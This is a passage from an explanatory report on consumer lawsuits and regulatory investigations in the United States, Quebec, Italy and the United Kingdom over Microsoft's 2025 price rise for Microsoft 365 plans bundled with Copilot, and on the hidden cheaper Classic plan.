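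American customers who tried to cancel saw different options. In January 2025, a reader of Tsai, the software blogger who could not find Classic, wrote that Microsoft had offered her another year at US$69.99 with the AI features included, rising to about US$99 the year after. This was a typical retention offer, a temporary discount separate from Classic.

Tsai had more trouble when his plan came up for renewal in November 2026. Microsoft tried to charge an old card not listed in his account, and kept treating him as a Family subscriber although he had Personal. He saw no Personal plans until he had cancelled and signed up again, at US$9.99 a month. Cancelling that subscription did not show him Classic either, and he intends to try again in February.

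Tsai also noticed in January 2025 that Microsoft advertised the US$99.99 yearly plan as 41 per cent cheaper than paying US$9.99 a month. The real saving is about 17 per cent. The old yearly price of US$69.99 would be about 41 per cent cheaper than paying the new monthly price for a year, so Microsoft may have failed to update the figure.

### Mass arbitration in the United States

Microsoft's services agreement makes it hard for an American to get the US$30 back. Customers agree to take disputes to arbitration, in which a private, neutral arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. They also give up the right to join a class action, in which one customer sues on behalf of many, and hardly anyone would go through arbitration alone for US$30.

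Lawyers have responded with mass arbitration. They sign up hundreds or thousands of customers with the same complaint and file a separate claim for each at about the same time. One customer could win where another loses, and people who do not sign up get nothing. Much of the pressure on the company comes from the cost, because the company usually pays most of the fees in consumer arbitration, and thousands of small claims can cost more to defend than to settle.

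ClassAction.org, a website that finds clients for lawyers, was advertising for Microsoft 365 subscribers by 23 December 2025. On that date, *Attorneys Investigate Microsoft 365 AI Price Hike* (Armstrong, 2025) put the matter at the top of the site's newsletter. The site's recruitment page, *Microsoft 365 AI Price Hike Arbitration*, last updated in March 2026, seeks people in 13 states and the District of Columbia who would have chosen the cheaper plan if they had known about it. The lawyers take a percentage of any award and charge nothing if they lose. According to the page, a claim could be worth "$500 or more", depending on state law.

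That figure is more than sixteen times the yearly price difference, so it is not an estimate of what people overpaid. It probably comes from state consumer laws, some of which give a successful claimant a fixed minimum sum even when the loss is small. It is also advertising, and the site does not guarantee any payment.

The allegations closely follow the ACCC's, including the suspicion that Microsoft hid Classic on purpose. The lawyers also seem to have borrowed the Australian dates. ClassAction.org seeks people whose plans renewed after 1 November 2024, and Class Action U, a second recruiting site, uses the same date in *Microsoft 365*. But Microsoft did not raise US prices until 16 January 2025, so an American who renewed in November or December 2024 should have paid the old price.

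The later date also gives Microsoft a better defense than it has in Australia. Microsoft announced the American increase and named Classic in the same post, whereas Australians waited eleven weeks for any public mention of the plan. ClassAction.org is therefore wrong if it means that Microsoft told nobody outside the cancellation process. The claimants would do better to rely on the renewal emails. Their task is easier than the ACCC's in one respect, because each claimant can testify that they would have picked Classic, while the Australian court may have to estimate how many of 2.7 million people would have.

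No filed claim has become public. One could have been filed in arbitration, which is private, but the only evidence so far is that lawyers have been looking for clients.

### The proposed class action in Quebec

A Quebec subscriber, A. John, has asked the province's Superior Court to authorize a class action against Microsoft, the Quebec legal news site Droit-inc reported on 28 October in *Action collective contre Microsoft* (2026). A court case is possible there because Quebec's consumer law prohibits contract terms that force consumers into arbitration or stop them from joining a class action.

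John says she has been a Microsoft customer since 1996. On 14 February 2025, the price of her Personal plan rose from C$8 to C$11.50 a month, before tax. Microsoft had written to subscribers the month before to say that they didn't need to do anything and that it would charge their cards automatically. According to John, it also said their only alternative was to cancel. She alleges that the link for changing plans did not lead to the Classic plan, that Microsoft's Canadian online store did not list it, and that customers reached it only after about ten steps of the cancellation process. Consumer NZ had found it on the first page after "Cancel subscription". The Canadian screens may have been different, or her lawyers may have counted every click from logging in.

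John, like the ACCC, accuses Microsoft of misleading customers and leaving out an important fact. She also makes two claims that the ACCC has not: that Microsoft changed the contract unilaterally without meeting the legal conditions for doing so, and that it charged for a service nobody had requested. If she is right about this, Microsoft would have broken Quebec law even if every email had mentioned Classic, regardless of how many subscribers would have chosen the cheaper plan.

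She wants Microsoft to refund everything class members paid above the old prices and to pay punitive damages. If she has stayed on the plan, her refund would be C$73.50 before tax for the 21 payments from February 2025 to October 2026. The proposed class includes everyone living in Quebec who has paid for a Personal or Family plan with Copilot since 16 January 2025. That includes people who first subscribed after the increase and so never had a cheaper plan, and Microsoft could reasonably ask the court to exclude them.

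John also asks the court to order Microsoft to bring back Classic, or an equivalent without Copilot, at the old price for members who still subscribe. That goes further than the refunds in Australia and New Zealand, where Microsoft closed the plan to newcomers at the end of 2025.

The case cannot proceed until a judge authorizes it. The judge will consider whether the members' claims raise similar questions, whether the facts alleged could justify the orders John wants, whether a class action is more practical than joining individual cases, and whether John can properly represent the group. Authorization would not mean Microsoft had broken the law. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a decision.

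## Italy's investigation and its rejection of Microsoft's proposed remedy

On 26 June 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026), or AGCM, announced that it was investigating how Microsoft had told Italian subscribers about the Copilot price rise. Microsoft proposed to settle the case by giving clearer information and offering three free months to customers who moved to a cheaper plan. The AGCM rejected the proposal in September, and the case continues.

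The case, numbered PS13129, is against Microsoft Ireland Operations, which contracts with consumers in Europe, and the Italian subsidiary Microsoft S.r.l. The AGCM, which enforces both consumer and competition law, is investigating a possible unfair commercial practice toward consumers. It has not accused Microsoft of abusing its market power, although some headlines, such as The Next Web's *Italy opens an antitrust probe into Microsoft 365’s AI price rise*, describe an antitrust case. The AGCM itself decides whether a company has broken the law and sets the fine, whereas the ACCC has to persuade a court.

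### Italian prices

Microsoft raised its Italian prices in mid-January 2025, when it extended Copilot to most of the world. According to Punto Informatico's *Aumenti Microsoft 365*, both plans went up by €3 a month or €30 a year.

| Plan | Billing | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Yearly | €69 | €99 | 43% |
| Personal | Monthly | €7 | €10 | 43% |
| Family | Yearly | €99 | €129 | 30% |
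| Family | Monthly | €10 | €13 | 30% |

Italian reports differ on whether customers could still get the Classic plan when the AGCM opened its case. QuiFinanza's *Microsoft aumenta i prezzi, in Italia interviene l'Antitrust* (2026) listed it as available, with Personal Classic at €69 a year, while Punto Informatico wrote of it in the past tense.

Microsoft also raised its prices for business customers on 1 July 2026, five days after the AGCM's announcement. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reported that Microsoft justified that increase by citing new AI, security and management features. The increase is easy to confuse with the January 2025 change, which is the subject of the AGCM's case. QuiFinanza put the number of Microsoft 365 users at almost 400 million, several times the 84 million household subscribers Microsoft had in January 2025.

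### What the AGCM objects to

The AGCM suspects that Microsoft told subscribers about the price rise in fragments and did not make it clear enough that it had added Copilot and Designer to the service. Customers may therefore have lacked the information they needed to decide whether to renew. The AGCM also objects that Microsoft seems to have put them on a new, more expensive plan unless they withdrew from the contract.

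The AGCM has not published the messages it is examining, but Microsoft's English-language pages from January 2025 suggest what the AGCM may mean by "fragmented". Microsoft told existing subscribers at the top of a support page that they would get Copilot automatically. In a separate note, it said prices might vary by region and would not change until the next renewal, but it gave no amount and did not connect the price with Copilot. In its worldwide announcement, Microsoft gave the American increase and referred everyone else to its online store. Its emails to Italians may have been clearer than these pages.

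ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft 365, rincaro con Copilot* argues that if customers are paying more partly for AI, they need to know its limits, who can use it and what happens when their credits run out. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Family/Premium* reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had since extended Copilot from the owner of a Family plan to every member.

When the AGCM announced its investigation, it questioned why Microsoft had moved customers to the new terms without asking, and whether they understood what had changed. It did not mention Classic, whereas the ACCC built its case in Australia on Microsoft's failure to mention that plan. Microsoft's public mention of Classic in January 2025 therefore addresses the Italian concerns less directly than the Australian ones.

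### Misleading and aggressive practices

The AGCM thinks Microsoft's conduct may have been both misleading and aggressive. These are separate categories in the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which Italy has written into its Consumer Code.

Misleading practices include omissions as well as false statements, much as in Australia. A practice is aggressive if the company uses harassment, coercion or "undue influence" to significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over consumers to pressure them, even without threats. In both cases, the practice must be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

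If Microsoft had emailed every Italian subscriber to state the €30 increase, explain Copilot and name Classic, it would have been hard to call the email misleading. But subscribers who did nothing would still have moved to the plan with Copilot and paid the extra €30, because Microsoft had made that the default. Such a default is hard to challenge under a rule against misleading customers, but it might fall under a rule against restricting their freedom. The remedy would then have to change the default or undo its effects.

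The AGCM's announcement was ambiguous on this point. The AGCM said that the way Microsoft communicated the information might be aggressive, which ties the allegation to the notices, but QuiFinanza took the aggressive practice to be the automatic renewal itself. The Italian version of the announcement, quoted in Sky TG24's *Antitrust indaga su aumento prezzo per il servizio 'Microsoft 365'* (2026), is a little stronger than the English one. It describes Microsoft as having "imposed" the new plan on customers and restricted their *autonomia negoziale*, roughly their freedom to choose their contracts. The AGCM made its objection to the default much clearer when it rejected Microsoft's proposal.

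European law gives the AGCM some support. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on fines the AGCM had imposed on two phone companies, Wind and Vodafone. They had sold SIM cards with voicemail and internet access already switched on, and charged customers for using them. The court held that if the companies had not properly told customers about these services and their cost, they had supplied services customers had not requested, which the directive always treats as an aggressive practice. Under the directive, authorities must also consider whether a company put up disproportionate barriers to ending a contract or switching to another product. Having to start cancelling a subscription to find a cheaper version of it could count as such a barrier.

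Microsoft can reasonably reply that it announced the new price in advance, and that subscribers had agreed to auto-renewal and could leave whenever they liked. In a 2019 case about the phone company Orange Polska, the Court of Justice said that undue influence requires active pressure that forces the consumer's will. It ruled that making customers sign a contract while a courier waited was not automatically aggressive. Microsoft can argue that a renewal notice, which puts less pressure on the consumer than a waiting courier, is certainly not automatically aggressive either.

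Italian courts have also been skeptical of treating a default as aggressive. In 2018 the AGCM fined Facebook €5 million for misleading users about its commercial use of their data and another €5 million for an aggressive practice involving preselected settings for sharing data with other companies. The courts upheld the first fine and annulled the second. The AGCM could argue that Microsoft's case is different because Microsoft charged customers money and because households depend so much on Office and their stored files. Even so, it will probably find the aggressive practice harder to prove than the misleading one.

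### How commitments work

A company under investigation in Italy can offer commitments, which are measures intended to resolve the AGCM's concerns. If the AGCM accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. The company avoids a fine, and customers may get a remedy sooner. The AGCM cannot accept commitments when a practice is both serious and plainly unfair.

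Companies make these offers on a standard form. The *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* that the French AI company Mistral AI filed in a separate case cites article 27(7) of the Consumer Code and article 10 of the AGCM's procedural rules as the legal basis. The company has to identify the conduct that the AGCM objected to when it opened the case and propose measures that deal with that conduct, not just offer customers an unrelated benefit.

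### The offer and the reasons for rejecting it

The news agency ANSA reported the rejection on 24 September 2026, quoting a letter from the AGCM to Microsoft and the other parties to the case. Microsoft had offered to improve the information it gave customers about the changes to their subscriptions, and to give three free months to those who decided to switch to a cheaper plan. The AGCM concluded that these measures would not remove the possible unfairness it had identified.

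The AGCM objected to the improved notices partly because they would come long after Microsoft had decided to impose the new terms. It added that Microsoft presented staying at the old price without AI only as a possibility. Clearer notices could help people leave the more expensive plan, but Microsoft would still have moved them to it without asking. Better wording alone seems unlikely to have met this objection.

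The AGCM called the three free months a "mere offer" and thought they might reach very few customers. It considered their value negligible compared with both the price increase and Microsoft's total gain from the practice. It also took Microsoft's size into account.

ANSA did not report which cheaper plan Microsoft meant. It was most likely Classic, because the AGCM referred to keeping the service at its old price without AI. If Microsoft meant Basic, customers would have had to give up the installed Office programs to get the free months.

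### What three free months were worth

By the time of the rejection, a subscriber who renewed a yearly plan in March 2025 and again in March 2026 had paid €60 more than at the old prices. A monthly subscriber who paid the new price on the 20th of each month from February 2025 had also paid €60 more, €3 extra in each of 20 payments. The table compares this with three months of Classic, assuming Microsoft would have charged the old prices for it.

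| Plan and billing | Extra paid by 24 September 2026 | Value of three months of Classic | Share of the extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, yearly | €60 | €17.25 | 29% |
| Personal, monthly | €60 | €21.00 | 35% |
| Family, yearly | €60 | €24.75 | 41% |
| Family, monthly | €60 | €30.00 | 50% |

The offer was worth more to customers who accepted it than "negligible" suggests. Someone who had renewed a yearly plan only once since the increase, for example in November 2025, had paid €30 extra, and three free months of Family Classic would have made up most of that. But free service was no use to anyone who wanted to stop using Office, and customers who kept Copilot would have received nothing.

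The AGCM's criticism is much stronger when applied to subscribers as a whole. Microsoft has not published how many household subscribers it has in Italy, but if a million people with yearly Personal plans had each renewed twice at the new price, they would have paid an extra €60 million in total. If 5 per cent of them had downgraded and taken the three months, the benefit would have been worth about €860,000, or 1.4 per cent of the extra €60 million.

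Microsoft had treated Australians better by refunding the full price difference to those who switched to Classic. On the same assumptions, the same offer in Italy would have cost Microsoft €3 million. It would have answered the complaint about value for those who switched, but the other 95 per cent would still have received nothing, so the AGCM might well have rejected it too.

A proposal to move everyone back to the old plan unless they chose Copilot would have had a better chance of being accepted, but the possible fine gave Microsoft little financial reason to offer it.

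### The possible fine

Under the Consumer Code, the AGCM can fine a company between €5,000 and €10 million for an unfair commercial practice, depending on how serious the practice was, how long it lasted and the company's finances. If the AGCM treated the misleading conduct and the aggressive conduct as two practices, as it did with Facebook, the maximum would be €20 million. A higher limit, based on turnover, applies only when consumer authorities in several EU countries act together under a formal procedure. The AGCM has not announced that it is taking part in one.

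These are small amounts for Microsoft. About 333,000 yearly subscribers paying an extra €30 each would have brought it €10 million in one year. That number of subscribers is 0.4 per cent of its household total worldwide, and it very probably has more than that in Italy. Unlike an Australian court, the AGCM cannot raise the maximum penalty to three times what the company gained.

If the AGCM rules against Microsoft, it can forbid the company to continue the practice as well as fine it, and can fine it again if it disobeys. If the AGCM found that moving customers to a more expensive plan by default was itself unlawful, Microsoft might have to ask Italian customers first, and other companies adding AI to their subscriptions would have to consider doing the same.

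### Microsoft's response and what happens next

When the AGCM opened the case, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was committed to complying with Italian consumer law and would cooperate (Calatayud, 2026, *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*). Microsoft does not appear to have commented publicly on the rejection, and it has not published a detailed defense like the one it filed in Australia.

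The AGCM rejected the commitments without ruling on whether Microsoft broke the law. It still has to finish gathering evidence and give Microsoft a chance to respond. Because Microsoft dealt with its customers online, it must also ask Italy's communications regulator for a non-binding opinion. The AGCM can then close the case or find a breach. Microsoft could appeal to the regional administrative court in Rome and then to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a decision or a new offer from Microsoft.

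The AGCM can obtain money for customers by accepting commitments that include it, but it cannot order Microsoft to compensate Italian subscribers if it finds a breach. Subscribers would have to go to the civil courts, where a finding against Microsoft would help them. Codacons, an Italian consumer association, has said it will seek refunds on users' behalf if the AGCM confirms the breach, according to Punto Informatico. Microsoft could still pay refunds voluntarily, and the AGCM could take that into account when setting a fine.

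## The United Kingdom's investigation

The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a case against Microsoft Ireland Operations on 27 July 2026 and announced it two days later. It is investigating whether Microsoft misled household subscribers before renewing their plans at a higher price with Copilot included. The CMA is still gathering evidence and has not found that Microsoft broke the law.

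In a separate inquiry, the CMA is examining Microsoft's market power in business software. In October it proposed giving the company "strategic market status", which could lead to new rules on how Microsoft bundles its products. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026).

### British prices and the free period before renewal

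From January 2025, Microsoft gave existing British subscribers Copilot at no extra cost until their paid period ended. It then moved them automatically to a more expensive plan that included Copilot, unless they picked another plan or cancelled. For a limited time, existing subscribers could switch to a Classic plan without the new features, while new customers could buy Personal and Family only with them. The CMA gave the plans' prices when it announced the case.

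| Plan | Billing | Classic | With Copilot | Difference | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Yearly | £59.99 | £84.99 | £25.00 | 42% |
| Personal | Monthly | £5.99 | £8.49 | £2.50 | 42% |
| Family | Yearly | £79.99 | £104.99 | £25.00 | 31% |
| Family | Monthly | £7.99 | £10.49 | £2.50 | 31% |

Subscribers on a yearly plan pay £25 a year more than Classic would cost, and those who pay monthly pay £30 more. Someone who renewed a yearly plan in March 2025 and again in March 2026 has paid £50 extra.

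The free period varied with the renewal date. Someone who had renewed in early January 2025 had Copilot free for almost a year, while someone due to renew at the end of February had it free for about six weeks. Microsoft can argue that the free period let people try the assistant before deciding whether it was worth the money. But people who received Copilot mid-subscription could have taken it for an ordinary update and not connected it with a price rise months later. Much depends on how Microsoft explained the increase, and the CMA has not published the messages it is examining.

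In its announcement, the CMA described Classic as offering "the same features they had access to before the changes, at the same price". That is closer to the Australian regulator's view than to Microsoft's view that moving to Classic was a downgrade. The CMA wrote this as background, not as a finding, but Microsoft would have to persuade the CMA otherwise to win that argument in Britain.

### What the CMA is asking

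The CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), says the investigation will examine whether customers received key information about the plans and the difference in cost before making a decision. The CMA is concerned that customers may not have had clear information about their options "upfront".

If the price difference is key information, an email that named Classic without saying it was £25 cheaper might not have been enough. If customers needed the information upfront, Microsoft could not easily rely on having shown them Classic after they began to cancel.

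As in the United States, Microsoft can point out that it mentioned Classic in the blog post announcing the change, though many subscribers would never have seen that post.

The CMA has not said that moving people to the new plan by default was itself unlawful, so better emails might have satisfied it. They would not have satisfied the Italian authority, which also objected to the default move.

The case rests on existing law against unfair commercial practices. Cochrane (2026), the CMA's head of consumer protection, noted in *Direct consumer enforcement* that new British subscription rules, meant to keep customers better informed and make cancelling easier, will take effect in January 2027. That is too late for them to govern the renewals that the CMA is investigating.

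### The power to decide without a court

Until April 2025, only a court could decide whether a business had broken British consumer law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allowed the CMA to decide this itself, fine companies and order them to compensate customers. Unlike the ACCC, the CMA does not need to persuade a judge first. A British judge would be involved only if Microsoft appealed or the CMA chose to go to court.

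The new powers took effect on 6 April 2025, according to the law firm TLT's *CMA issues first fine for breach of consumer law*. That was about eleven weeks after Microsoft announced the British change. The CMA can fine a company only for conduct on or after 6 April, under its *Direct consumer enforcement guidance* (2025). A fine could therefore cover an email that Microsoft sent in May 2025, but not one from February.

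Refunds are less certain. The CMA could probably order them for people who renewed in February or March 2025, before the starting date. When conduct continues past that date, the CMA can impose requirements for the earlier part if they were available under the old law, which has allowed for redress since 2015. However, its first decision under the new powers, against the driving schools AA and BSM, described misleading prices shown to people who booked from April 2025. If the CMA used the same start date for Microsoft, the earliest subscribers to pay the increase could be left without a refund for their first year.

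### From evidence to a decision

The CMA could open the case with only reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can now require Microsoft to hand over information and fine the company if it fails to do so without a reasonable excuse. The obvious requests are for the renewal emails, the cancellation screens and figures on how many people chose Classic.

If the evidence gives the CMA reasonable grounds to believe that Microsoft broke the law, it can issue a provisional notice setting out the alleged breach and any fine or orders it proposes. Microsoft could then inspect the CMA's file, reply in writing and present its arguments at a hearing. The CMA usually allows 20 to 40 working days for the written reply. The CMA can issue a final notice only if it is satisfied that the breach took place.

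Microsoft would have 60 days to appeal to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland. It could argue that the CMA had made an error of fact or law, or that the fine was unreasonable, and the court could overturn or change the decision. The right to appeal is an important safeguard when the same authority investigates a company and rules on it. But an appeal could mean a long wait for subscribers, because Microsoft would not have to pay a fine or compensation until it was over.

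The case could also end without a contested decision. The CMA (2025) says it can close an investigation because other work has become more important, or because it decides the company did nothing wrong. It can also accept undertakings, which are much like the commitments Microsoft offered in Italy and require no fine or admission of liability.

Microsoft has resolved a British consumer case this way before, when it gave the CMA undertakings about auto-renewing Xbox subscriptions and agreed to offer refunds to certain customers.

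Unlike a company that gives undertakings, one that settles has to admit that it broke the law and give up its right to appeal. In return, the CMA reduces the fine by up to 40 per cent, or up to 25 per cent if the company settles after the provisional notice. Microsoft is denying in Australia that similar conduct was unlawful, so it has good reason to prefer undertakings, even if a discounted fine would be small by its standards.

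### What Microsoft might have to pay

The maximum fine is 10 per cent of a company's global turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher. For Microsoft, 10 per cent would be tens of billions of dollars, far above the Italian limit. The CMA has named only the Irish company, but it can extend the requirements of a final notice to other companies in the group if it considers this just, reasonable and proportionate.

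The actual fine would depend on how serious the breach was and what Microsoft did about it. The CMA may reduce a fine if a company cooperates and acts quickly to fix the problem before a case opens. Microsoft does not appear to have offered British subscribers the same refund in the almost nine months between its apology in Australia and the opening of the British case.

Refunds could cost Microsoft more than a fine. The CMA can order a company to repay all or part of what customers lost and to compensate them for inconvenience. If it cannot identify the people affected at a reasonable cost, it can make the company pay a consumer charity instead. Microsoft's billing records should at least show who paid the higher price. The CMA must also weigh the benefit of any redress to consumers against the cost to the company. As in Australia, customers who accept a refund could have to give up the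 right to sue over the same conduct.

Microsoft has not published how many household subscribers it has in Britain. If the CMA ordered it to refund a million people £12.50 each, half of one year's £25 price difference, it would pay £12.5 million, more than all the fines the CMA has imposed under its new powers combined. The law firm Travers Smith's *Consumer Protection* (2026) predicts that redress could, over time, significantly exceed fines across the CMA's consumer cases.

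### The CMA's record so far

By mid-October 2026, according to Cochrane, the CMA had opened 20 investigations under the new powers and settled seven. It had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. The table shows its first decision and the three it announced in October.

| Company | Conduct | Fine | Refunds ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA and BSM driving schools | Left a compulsory booking fee out of the price first shown | £4.2 million | More than £760,000 |
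| Wayfair | Used countdown timers for offers that often continued afterwards | £4.8 million | None |
| Appliances Direct | Used similar sales pressure and pre-ticked boxes for paid extras | £1.2 million | About £432,000 |
| Gold's Gym | Left the joining fee out of its annual price | £45,000 | £9,220 |

These fines are very small compared with what the law would allow against Microsoft, but the companies fined are also far smaller. All three companies in the October decisions settled and received the full 40 per cent discount, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Announces Three Further Consumer Protection Infringement Decisions* (2026). Without the discount, Wayfair would have paid £8 million. The CMA also settled its earlier cases, so it has not yet had to defend one of these fines against a company that disputes the breach.

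The AA case was also simpler than Microsoft's. The driving schools charged a compulsory fee that was missing from the first price customers saw, and the CMA could confirm this from their websites. To rule against Microsoft, the CMA has to decide what people would have understood from a series of messages, and whether fuller information would have changed what they did.

The Appliances Direct case is a closer comparison. The company used pre-ticked boxes to add services such as installation to customers' orders, and the CMA made it refund an average of £25 per customer. Yearly Microsoft subscribers also pay £25 extra for Copilot. Under CMA guidance, customers do not consent to an extra charge merely by leaving a default option unchanged.

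Microsoft's subscribers also paid more because they didn't change a default setting. But the guidance covers optional extras added to a purchase, whereas Microsoft changed the whole plan and its price at renewal. The CMA has not invoked that rule in this case. The Appliances Direct decision is a more useful guide to a possible remedy. In that decision, the CMA ordered refunds for customers the company had automatically opted in, while in Australia Microsoft paid only those who switched plans by a deadline.

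### Microsoft's response and the timetable

A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was "reviewing the CMA's claims in detail" and remained committed to "working constructively" with the regulator, according to Reuters' *British regulator investigates whether Microsoft misled personal and family customers*. Microsoft said almost the same when the ACCC sued it. It has not published a fuller answer to the British allegations.

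The CMA set aside July to December 2026 for gathering evidence and promised an update by the end of the year. As of early December, there is no public sign of it. In it, the CMA might only extend the timetable, but it could also announce a provisional notice, undertakings or the closure of the case.

The AA investigation suggests how long the Microsoft case might take. According to the CMA's *Automobile Association Developments Limited* (2025), it opened the AA case on 17 November 2025 and planned to gather evidence until March. It imposed the fine five months after opening the case. At that pace, a decision on Microsoft would come around the end of December 2026. However, the AA settled, and if Microsoft contests its case, a decision is unlikely before well into 2027, because Microsoft's written reply to a provisional notice could take up to two months and a hearing would follow.
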